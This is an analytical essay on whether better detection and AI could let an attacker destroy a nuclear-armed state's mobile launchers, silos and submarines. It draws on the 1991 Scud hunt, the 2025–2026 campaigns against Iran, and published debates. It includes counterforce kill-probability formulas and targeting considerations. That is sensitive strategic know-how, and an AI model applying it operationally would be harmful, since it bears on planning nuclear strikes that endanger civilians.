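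In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects searchers to gain most from repeated, covert contact with the same target through many kinds of source, including satellites, drones, security cameras, hacked computers, mobile phones and informers. A launcher that looks like a lorry from above might still appear in a hacked maintenance record. Bracken offers little public evidence that anyone has yet combined these sources successfully against nuclear missiles, but disguises that work against only one sensor do have this weakness.

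Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera does not fool radar. But they warn that several systems can fail together. They cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 despite carrying cameras, radar and laser sensors. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of the person's path. Software that tracks launchers would need to keep such a record even when its sensors disagreed.

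Crews would also have little experience of hiding on the scale a war might require. Bracken wrote in 2020 that no country had ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. The first full dispersal would probably happen in a severe crisis, when the enemy would be listening for the orders the crews needed.

### Geist's case for the hider

RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in the book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception more than detection. According to Lin's review of the book, Geist also argues that more data will not remove the uncertainty of war.

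Some surveillance data will be wrong, including some that the enemy has deliberately falsified. To decide which reports to ignore, analysts need a theory of how the enemy might be deceiving them. They can look for more data to support the theory, but that data may be false too.

The second reason is computational complexity, or how much computing a problem requires. Many arrangements of forces could explain the same sensor reports. More reports rule some of them out, but the software must reconcile each new report with all the others. In the worst cases, Geist argues, this work grows faster than the available computing power, and the answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

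Lin points out that real searches may not resemble the worst cases, and that approximate answers often take much less computing. If an attacker only wants to limit damage, this weakens the second reason considerably, but an attacker who wants to disarm the enemy has less use for an approximation that misses a few launchers. The argument about false data seems stronger, because faster computers do not make the data more accurate.

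Geist also expects states to use AI to produce the false data. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false radio signals and radar deception. A commander might then see a complete and convincing but false picture of the battlefield. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the development of superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible.

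Past predictions of perfect surveillance have failed, which gives some support to Geist's argument. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, said that by 2025 it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. That date has passed, and mobile missiles can still hide. But AI can also help searchers spot fakes, and Geist does not show whether hiders or searchers will improve faster.

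Countries probably differ in how well they can counter better detection. Fetter and Sankaran judge that technologically advanced and determined states, which would include Russia and China, can offset the new threats to their nuclear forces. North Korea has fewer resources of its own, but Fetter and Sankaran think it could get Russian or Chinese help in fooling American software.

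## What the hunts for launchers in Iraq and Iran showed

No armed force has tried to destroy all of a nuclear-armed state's missile launchers. The closest tests were in wars where the launchers carried conventional missiles. Coalition forces hunted Iraqi launchers in 1991, Israel hunted Iranian launchers in June 2025, and the United States and Israel hunted Iranian launchers together in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

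### The Scud hunt of 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. American planners knew of 28 fixed launchers in western Iraq and thought Iraq had about 36 mobile ones. They bombed the fixed sites on the first night, but Iraq used only mobile launchers. It had already hidden many of them, some as early as August 1990. The first missiles hit Israel on the second night of the war.

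The coalition carried out about 1,460 strikes against Iraq's missile force. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or possible hiding places such as culverts and road bridges, and about 30 per cent hit factories and support sites. Only about 215 were reported attacks on mobile launchers. Pilots flew roughly 1,000 more patrols looking for Scuds but bombed other targets instead.

Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers and American special forces claimed at least nine more, a total of more than twice the estimated size of the force. American investigators later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, though they thought a handful of the claims might be true. UN inspectors had no hard evidence either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. At least 19 mobile launchers survived the war, so if Iraq started with 36, the coalition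 destroyed at most 17.

Many of the vehicles the pilots hit were decoys or ordinary lorries. On 30 January 1991 the American command showed reporters a video of an attack on what it said were at least three launchers, but the vehicles were probably fuel trucks. UN observers who later examined Iraq's best decoys could not tell them from real launchers by eye from more than about 23 metres away.

Knowing where to look did not help the pilots much. In late 1990 the US Air Force tested its aircraft against a real Scud launcher, and crews who had its exact coordinates could hardly find it at night. During the war, patrolling crews saw missiles being launched 42 times but located the launcher well enough to drop bombs only eight times. A launcher could also drive five miles in ten minutes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, which left an aircraft 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres)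 to search.

The Iraqi crews had learned from their war with Iran. They cut the time needed to set up and fire from as much as 90 minutes to under 30, fired mostly at night, and probably received their orders by landline or courier. American and British special forces searched on the ground as well, but aircraft took 50 minutes or more to bomb a target after a British team spotted it.

Iraq's launches fell from an average of 4.7 a day in the first week to 1.5 a day afterwards, even though there were few or no confirmed launcher kills. The hunt probably contributed by forcing crews to spend more time hiding, although launches picked up again towards the end of the war. A drop in launches is therefore poor evidence that an attacker has destroyed launchers.

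### The hunts in Iran

Israel did much better in June 2025. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann considers that 12-day campaign arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers from the air on a large scale, according to a March 2026 summary of his analysis by the news site Hvylya. The United States and Israel did so again on a larger scale in 2026. Israel claimed to have put more than 300 Iranian launchers out of action, and both countries published dozens of videos of the strikes. Given what happened in 1991, videos alone are not enough to confirm the losses, but other governments also estimated that they were high.

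Progress slowed after the first week, however. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report of 13 March, gives an Israeli estimate that about two-thirds of Iran's launchers had been destroyed, up from 60 per cent a week earlier. Two Western assessments also put the figure at 60 per cent. Over the previous three days, Iran had launched a steady rate of about 21 ballistic missiles a day at targets in the Gulf.

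By early April, American and Israeli estimates differed widely, as Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Share of launchers left | How it treated buried launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Israel | 40% | Not stated |
| 12 March | Israel | About 33% | Not stated |
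| 13 March | Two Western assessments | 40% | Not stated |
| Early April | United States | About 50% | May include them |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% | Excludes them |

If 300 launchers were 60 per cent of the total, Iran began the war with about 500. On that basis, the United States thought in April that about 250 were left, and Israel thought 100 to 125 could be used. The difference of 125 to 150 would be mostly launchers shut inside tunnels and caves. American and Israeli aircraft had been bombing the tunnel entrances and the bulldozers that Iran sent to reopen them. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance cannot fire, but its crew may be able to dig it out a week later.

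On the same assumption, Israel's figures imply about 300 launchers destroyed in the first week, 30 to 35 in the second, and only 40 to 65 in the three weeks after that. The easiest targets were probably gone by then, and Iran was adapting. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Express Tribune, thought Iran was probably saving its launchers by firing less often and relying more on drones. Sources told Britzky and colleagues that Iran had also had some success firing launchers and moving them before anyone could track them.

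American officials preferred to count attacks, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 19 March that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent since the start of the war. If half the launchers were intact, each was firing about a fifth as often as before, and even on Israel's lower count of intact launchers, less than half as often. Some of the fall therefore came from crews hiding, saving missiles or losing touch with their commanders. According to Hvylya, Hoffmann found that Iran's salvos were smaller and less coordinated than in 2025, and thought that small units were now firing under authority delegated in advance.

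### How many missiles were left

Estimates of how many missiles Iran had left varied even more than estimates of its launchers. In early April Israeli ministers were told in a briefing that Iran had only 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. In May Small Wars Journal (2026) described classified American assessments, first reported by the New York Times, that Iran had kept roughly 70 per cent of its pre-war missiles, including cruise missiles, and had rebuilt 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

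These numbers are hard to reconcile. Israel had estimated that Iran had up to 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war, and 70 per cent of that would be 1,750. But Iran had fired at least 789 by mid-March, which would leave about 1,700 even if the bombing had destroyed none. Either the original stockpile was larger than Israel thought, or the American figure included many cruise missiles or newly built ones.

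In November American intelligence estimated, with low confidence, that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Intel Says Iran Still Has At Least 1,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that Israeli officers by then thought Iran had more than 1,500 ballistic missiles. Iran had been assembling new ones, mainly from stored parts, but more slowly than before the war, so Israel's April figure was probably much too low or left out missiles trapped underground.

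An attacker's list of targets can also be incomplete from the start, and the attacker can measure progress only against the targets on it. Before the 1991 air campaign, American planners listed one large complex and a uranium mine as Iraqi nuclear sites. By the end of the war their list had grown to eight sites, and they believed they had destroyed most of them. UN inspectors then found that 21 sites had been involved in the nuclear program.

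### What AI did in the campaign

American forces used AI heavily in the war against Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American commanders also used Claude to assess intelligence and simulate battles. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

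These accounts describe AI in targeting generally and do not credit it with finding mobile launchers. Most of the 1,000 targets suggested on the first day were probably bases, buildings and other sites that analysts had listed before the war. Ranking known sites and matching weapons to them is very different from finding a launcher that has recently moved.

Hoffmann explains the success against launchers in other ways. According to Hvylya, he credits intelligence gathered before the war on the bases where Iran stored its launchers and the routes they would take when they dispersed. This intelligence could have come from spies, intercepted messages or satellites, and machine learning may have helped analysts sort it. Hoffmann also presumes that many drones flew over Iran almost unopposed and watched continuously. A drone that stays overhead has no revisit gap, and a person watching its video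 can follow a launcher without AI.

The drones could fly because the attackers controlled most of the sky. By mid-March they had destroyed as much as 80 per cent of Iran's air defences, according to The Express Tribune, although small anti-aircraft missiles still made some areas dangerous. Control of the air does not fully explain the better results, because the coalition also had it over Iraq in 1991 and found almost no launchers. Coalition aircraft generally stayed above 4,600 metres and circled near the launch areas instead of over them. Most of the improvement probably came from drones that can stay overhead, better sensors and better intelligence about Iran's bases.

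AI may well have sped up all of this. Software that analyzes drone video could have spotted launchers sooner, and Maven could have sent their positions to a pilot within minutes, compared with the 50 minutes that British teams waited in 1991. Nobody has published a comparison showing how many of the 300 launchers would have escaped without AI.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards (about 90 metres) from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an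 Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times.

The American target database still listed the building as military. An intelligence analyst had noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a program not linked to the database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Officials later reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old images and did not correct the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Sgourdou (2026), summarising a CNN report for HuffPost Greece in July, wrote that military staff had also ignored warnings in the database that its information was old.

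Early accounts blamed people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report of 11 March, attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who gave a similar account. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that information.

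In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan, the review found that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike on the school, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, goes further than that finding. Overreliance on AI could have contributed even if no program chose the school, because officers who relied on AI may have skipped hours of checking that analysts used to do.

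The error at Minab persisted even though the target did not move, nobody was hiding it and the correct information was public, as the school had its own website. A nuclear attacker would face the same problem with garages, tunnels and clearings that had changed use since someone last checked, and would have much less time to discover the change.

### How far this carries over to a nuclear-armed state

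Destroying 60 per cent of a country's launchers in about a week is a remarkable result in a conventional war, but it would be far too slow against a nuclear-armed state. By mid-March Iran had fired at least 789 ballistic missiles. If one in a hundred had carried a nuclear warhead, Iran would have fired seven or eight nuclear weapons. An attacker facing a nuclear-armed state would have to destroy the launchers before their crews received an order to fire, which might come within minutes.

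Surviving launchers also matter more when they carry nuclear missiles. If an attacker left 20 to 25 per cent of 100 nuclear launchers able to fire, as in Israel's lower estimate for Iran, the other side could still launch at least 20 nuclear missiles.

Suppression is also much less useful against a nuclear force. In a conventional war, keeping a crew in a tunnel for fear of drones protects the attacker's cities and bases that day nearly as well as destroying it would. A nuclear crew can stay hidden for a week and still destroy a city when it comes out. The 90 per cent fall in Iranian attacks is therefore the least relevant figure for nuclear deterrence, though American officials cited it most.

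The campaign against Iran also depended on drones that could fly over the country for weeks. Any nuclear-armed state would notice an attacker destroying its air defences, and its leaders would then have time to disperse or use their launchers.

Iranian crews also had the disadvantage of having to come out repeatedly to fire, and each launch gave away a position. A nuclear crew might fire only once. In 1991, pilots over Iraq waited for the flash of a launch before going after the launcher, a tactic that would be useless if the first missile carried a nuclear warhead.

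Some differences would favour a nuclear attacker. Pilots over Iraq often failed to find a launcher even when they knew which square mile it was in. By Li's figures, a single 100-kiloton warhead would cover about ten square miles, so a nuclear attacker would not need to see the launcher. Collapsing tunnel entrances might also be enough if the attacker could end the war before the crews dug themselves out. North Korea, the smallest of the nuclear-armed states that rely mainly on mobile launchers, has about a fourteenth of Iran's area to hide them in.

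The result in Iran is therefore better evidence for damage limitation than for a disarming strike, and it supports damage limitation only if the other side holds its fire for days. The most useful figure for judging a nuclear first strike would be the number of launchers destroyed in the opening hours, while many were still in garages the attackers already knew about, but Israel's counts cover whole weeks.

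## Whether better detection makes a disarming strike possible

A disarming strike has to destroy every launcher. If an attack destroys each of 100 launchers independently with probability p, the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 35% |
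| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers. For a 90 per cent chance, the attacker could miss no more than about one launcher in a thousand on average.

p also combines the success rates of five steps in the kill chain: finding, identifying and tracking the launcher, getting a warhead there in time, and destroying it. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, p is only about 95 per cent. For p to reach 99.9 per cent, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. Extra warheads can make up for poor aim or a slightly old position, but not for a launcher the attacker has not found.

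Many nuclear-armed states also have silos or submarines. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying all of a state's launchers, and the same chance for all of its silos and for all of its submarines, would have about a 73 per cent chance of destroying all three forces.

### Errors that many launchers share

These figures assume that failures are independent, but one mistake can save many launchers at once. Suppose two attackers each expect one of 100 launchers to survive, on average. The first makes unrelated errors, so it has a 37 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and almost no chance of leaving five or more. The second will destroy every launcher unless the enemy has a way to hide 50 of them. There is a 2 per cent chance of that, in which case the attacker faces 50 missiles.

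So p¹⁰⁰ can understate an attacker's chances when errors are shared. The second attacker would find it hard to know that the risk is 2 per cent and not 20, because peacetime tracking reveals little about tricks kept for wartime. If the tracking record suggested 99.9 per cent for each launcher, but there was a one-in-five chance of such a trick, the chance of complete success would fall from 90 to 72 per cent, and buying more warheads would not raise it.

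Missiles can share errors too. Leitenberg lists bias among the constraints on counterforce, along with reliability and timing. Bias is an error that makes every warhead miss in the same direction, and a faulty map of the Earth's gravity could cause it.

### What accuracy has done to silos

In their 2017 article, Lieber and Press argued that technology was weakening both hardening and concealment. Their case is strongest on hardening, where an attacker already knows where the targets are. The usual model for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

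P = R × (1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²))

where R is the chance that the missile works, r is the distance within which its warhead would destroy the silo, and CEP (circular error probable) is the median distance by which warheads miss.

Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives a CEP of 183 metres for the best American land-based missile in 1985 and about 120 metres for the current version. If one missile in five malfunctions and r is about 233 metres, the formula gives a missile a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance now. These figures nearly match the 54 and 75 per cent in Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*. Perfect accuracy would add only six points to the current figure, because more silos would now survive through malfunctions than through misses.

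Submarine-launched missiles have improved much more. According to the Belfer Center summary, one of their warheads had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. The later article puts the current figure at about 80 per cent.

Firing several warheads at each silo can compensate for malfunctions, and a third or fourth warhead becomes useful as misses become rare. For decades planners thought that more than two would be wasted because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys another warhead. Warheads must arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or one explosion can destroy the next warhead. Six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can wreck anything flying through it. Fratricide matters only when a warhead explodes too far away to destroy the silo, since the dust then protects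 an intact target. If a warhead hits, the silo is already destroyed, and a warhead that malfunctions on the way usually raises no dust to block the next one.

In Lieber and Press's model, a 1985 attack with two warheads on each of 200 silos would have left 42 intact. They say a comparable attack in 2018 could have destroyed all 200. But Press gives two current warheads a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo, which would leave about eight intact, so the claim that all 200 could be destroyed must also depend on other improvements. With four warheads per silo, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, the attacker would have about a 73 per cent chance of destroying all 200. That attack would need 800 warheads, nearly half of those the United States has deployed.

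A disarming strike would need fewer missiles if the attacker could reassign targets while the first missiles were in flight. If a missile fails and its crew can detect the failure, another missile held in reserve can take over its target. The United States installed equipment that can change a missile's target within minutes, first at its land-based launch centres in the 1990s and then on submarines in the early 2000s. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans use the equipment this way.

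Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The destructive radius grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so halving the miss distance lets a warhead with an eighth of the yield destroy the same target. An accurate warhead can explode high enough to avoid most of the fallout and still destroy a hardened target. With far fewer deaths, a leader might consider an attack they would never order if it killed tens of millions of people.

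### The dispute over concealment

In Lieber and Press's North Korean case study, American radar satellites could image the roads around missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and drones could watch the whole road network continuously.

A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres after 90 minutes, so the result depends mostly on the drones. Lieber and Press think stealthy drones could probably operate over North Korea. They admit in a footnote that the result cannot be applied directly to countries as large as Russia and China, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*.

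Their evidence on submarines comes mainly from the Cold War. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that it gives no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. Better listening and data processing helped the United States against noisy Soviet boats, but further improvements may not work against quiet ones, because physics limits how far faint sounds can be heard. Snyder and Pelopidas wanted any claim that American submarines are vulnerable to start with the greatest distance at which a searcher could detect one. The public estimate of the submarines' noise, 90 to 110 decibels, dates from the 1980s.

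In 2018, Lieber and Press answered a similar objection from the physicist Alvin Saperstein. They pointed to the trailing of Soviet submarines during the Cold War and said that new American submarines would have to evade sensors developed over the next 30 to 40 years. This is a good reason not to take submarines' safety for granted, but it does not give the detection range that Snyder and Pelopidas asked for.

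In the same 2018 exchange, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald criticized Lieber and Press for listing improvements in searching without comparing them with improvements in hiding. They also noted that only the United States and Russia then kept a large share of their weapons in silos. China has since built many more silos. Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures can work, but that rich countries can afford them more easily than poor ones. They added that aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts also depend on hardened shelters.

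This considerably narrows the disagreement between Lieber and Press and their critics. Lieber and Press do not think the United States is about to lose its ability to retaliate, and their critics do not show that North Korea could keep its ability to retaliate. Press also fairly objects to studies that test one sensor at a time, since the United States hunts with many sensors and practises for years in peacetime. But combining sensors helps much less in the open ocean, where there are too few of them.

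### Launch on warning and missile defence

A state that launches on warning can retaliate even if its silos would not survive an attack. Suppose an attack would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the defender's missiles if the defender waited. If there is a one-in-four chance that the defender detects the attack and launches before it lands, the chance of success falls to 68 per cent. Failure could also be much worse for the attacker, because the defender could fire hundreds of missiles instead of one or two.

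An attacker can try to leave the defender too little time to respond. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, puts missile flight time at about 30 minutes from Russia to the United States and about 10 minutes from the North Atlantic to Moscow. But destroying mobile launchers and submarines may take much longer than hitting silos, and Press notes that this could warn the defender of a wider attack. Von Hippel worries most that a state that fears for its missiles will rely more on launch on warning, and may then fire because of a false alarm.

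Missile defence helps the attacker by stopping some of the retaliation. If the strike destroys each launcher with probability p and the defence stops each surviving missile with probability d, the chance that a given launcher does no harm rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With p at 95 per cent and d at 80 per cent, that chance rises to 99 per cent, and the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from 100 launchers rises from 0.6 to 37 per cent.

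Press thinks defences can now "mop up" a few survivors for the first time, partly because new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as older ones. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so the new radars have about 2.4 times the range. Press does not expect the defences to be impenetrable.

The calculation also assumes one warhead per launcher. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said a submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let 20 through. Missiles can also release decoys, and a decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool the rest. Winter-Levy cited talk of the United States spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal of Russia's size. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into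 a port.

### The debate over advanced AI

Recent writers have asked whether a much more capable AI could overcome all these obstacles. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligent AI would find an adversary's weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They consider this possible but far from obvious. Nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines, they aren't connected to a network that an attacker could hack, and a more intelligent AI could not change how sound travels through water.

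They also expect threatened states to take desperate measures, such as systems that launch automatically. A weak state might threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. That threat seems less convincing than they suggest, because most of the smoke in models of nuclear winter comes from burning cities.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in 2026 that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would need near-certainty about submarines, launchers and silos all at once and could never rehearse the attack. An attacker might also try to stop surviving forces from receiving orders to fire. A cyberattack could delay those orders, but the attacker could not test it on the real network without risking discovery, and some states have arrangements to retaliate even if their leaders are dead.

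Their argument depends on defenders adapting about as fast as AI improves. They accept that "windows of vulnerability" could open if AI improves faster. Winter-Levy thinks defenders would notice an attacker filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice better software for analysing data that the attacker already collects. A state can't respond to a breakthrough it doesn't know about, but it can take precautions such as varying its patrols and keeping some countermeasures secret. Even if the technology improved suddenly, armed forces would need time to adopt it.

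*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is less reassuring. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any surviving missiles and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In Pimpale's view, cost has so far prevented all this. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford huge constellations of radar and laser satellites, swarms of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices.

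The argument assumes that AI can remove most of the cost, which is a demanding assumption on Pimpale's own figures. Two American rocket companies spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching their products. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale replies that production includes a lot of office work and that expensive components often contain cheap parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

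Even a tenfold cut in the price of interceptors might not make missile defence cheaper than attack. Pimpale's example starts with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, so a tenfold cut would only make the two prices equal. In the example where defence becomes clearly cheaper, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredth of the original price.

A tenfold cut in cost would matter more for tracking launchers, since it would reduce MacDonald's estimate for space radar from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions. But Pimpale has the defender build more weapons, sabotage the rival's AI or negotiate a treaty, and omits nets, decoys and jammers, which are already cheap. The case for finding submarines also relies on lasers that need clear weather and on radar detecting wakes, which Sanchez and Stefanick give good reasons to doubt.

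Pimpale may still be right about what AI can do for engineering. AI systems have made discoveries in mathematics and physics, and similar progress in engineering could make satellites and drones much cheaper. The mid-2030s date is harder to accept because it leaves less than ten years to design, build and launch these systems, and rivals would see many of the launches.

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks AI has already made mobile targets much easier to track. Bracken compares this to American car insurers' phone apps, which can record where customers drive, how hard they accelerate and whether they run stop signs. From these patterns, the insurer can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A military could build a similar picture of a missile crew by combining many sources.

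The comparison works only if the attacker can get data of similar quality. Drivers install the app in return for a discount, but a missile crew can leave its phones at the base. Bracken warns more broadly that the next 15 years will be more dangerous. This could be true even if nobody ever achieves a disarming strike, because AI would only have to make governments less sure that their missiles would survive one. Bracken also expects rivals to copy or counter any technical advantage quickly, which makes a lasting ability to disarm an enemy less likely but could produce repeated periods of fear.

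### Disarming, limiting damage and coercing

An attacker that wants to disarm an enemy with 100 launchers needs p, the chance of destroying each launcher, to be close to 99.9 per cent. Damage limitation can work at much lower rates. At 90 per cent, about ten missiles would survive instead of 100, and the attacker might save dozens of cities. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing split over whether damage limitation is worth planning for. Most academic specialists think it is pointless and dangerous, because ten per cent of a large arsenal would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as very important.

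A damage-limiting strike makes sense only if the other side is likely enough to fire anyway. Suppose a leader believes there is a probability q that an enemy will launch all 100 of its missiles, and that striking first would destroy a share p of them. If the leader waits, the enemy fires 100q missiles on average. If the leader attacks first, it fires 100(1 − p), assuming it launches every missile that survives. By this crude calculation, attacking looks better whenever q is greater than 1 − p. If p is 60 per cent, the leader would have to put the chance of an enemy attack above 40 per cent, but if p is 90 per cent, anything above 10 per cent would be enough. Better detection could therefore make a first strike more tempting well before it made a disarming strike possible. The calculation ignores the people the strike would kill and the chance that the enemy never meant to attack.

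A state can also try to use its advantage to frighten an enemy into backing down. Whether this works depends less on how often a disarming strike would succeed than on what the enemy believes. Green and Long (2017), in *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, see a nuclear crisis as a contest over who will accept more risk. If one side has a reasonable chance of surviving a nuclear war as a functioning society and the other does not, the weaker side may expect its opponent to hold out longer. They were replying to Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, who oppose an American attempt to gain such an advantage over China.

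Glaser and Fetter say that existing American options for small nuclear strikes already deter China from starting a nuclear exchange. They also warn that China might use its missiles early if they were vulnerable. Green and Long consider these claims contradictory, but both could be true. A government could be deterred from starting a small exchange while its force was secure, but fire once it thought it was about to lose that force.

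Coercion also conflicts with secrecy. An attacker can use a new way of tracking launchers to coerce an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but an enemy that knows can start to counter it. Fear may not produce concessions either. Von Hippel cites Daniel Ellsberg's account of 1961, when the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union that American satellites had revealed how far behind the Soviets were in long-range missiles. Ellsberg believed this drove Khrushchev to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba.

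### Why a few surviving warheads may still deter

Specialists disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. As Press describes it, optimists think even a small chance of losing a couple of cities would stop almost any rational leader. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work on the most aggressive leaders too, including desperate ones in the middle of a war. Most nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when planning their forces. For years China was the exception, but it has since moved towards a force that would make retaliation certain.

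History partly supports the optimists. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Winter-Levy notes that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have had little success in coercing it. North Korea's small nuclear arsenal is one reason, and its artillery, which can reach Seoul, is another.

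Uncertainty makes a small force a stronger deterrent. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and doubts that the president would simply believe them. If the true certainty were 99 per cent for each of 100 launchers, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one missile surviving. Few leaders would accept that risk in peacetime, but a leader convinced that all 100 missiles were about to be launched might.

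## The United States, Britain and France

Of these three allies, only the United States says openly that it plans to attack other states' nuclear weapons, so it has the most to gain from finding hidden launchers. Britain and France have far smaller forces and make no such claim. Whether an enemy could find their submarines matters more to them.

### American counterforce from 2013 to 2024

American presidents direct nuclear targeting through secret employment guidance, which sets out what the Pentagon's war plans must achieve. The Pentagon gives Congress a public summary of this guidance. In the 2013 summary, the Obama administration committed itself to "significant counterforce capabilities". It rejected a strategy of threatening cities and one of minimum deterrence, which means keeping only the few weapons needed to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

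The first Trump administration went further, saying that after a large-scale nuclear attack the United States would aim at "preventing further nuclear employment", according to James Acton in *Optimal Deterrence*. Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, is a leading critic of counterforce.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review gave nuclear weapons three roles: deterring strategic attack, reassuring allies, and achieving American objectives if deterrence fails. A state that wanted only to punish an attacker would have little use for the third role. President Biden's 2024 guidance was the fourth revision since the end of the Cold War, according to Mount and Kristensen's *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (2024). Under this guidance, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear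 Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the United States must keep counterforce capabilities to reduce its adversaries' ability to use nuclear weapons against it and its allies. The department again rejected minimum deterrence and the targeting of cities.

American policy on when to use nuclear weapons is vaguer. The United States would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It promises not to use them against non-nuclear states that keep their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it also wants to deter non-nuclear attacks with "strategic-level effect", and does not list which attacks would qualify. It also does not say whether it would attack another state's nuclear forces first, or only after that state had begun firing.

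### The secret review of 2026

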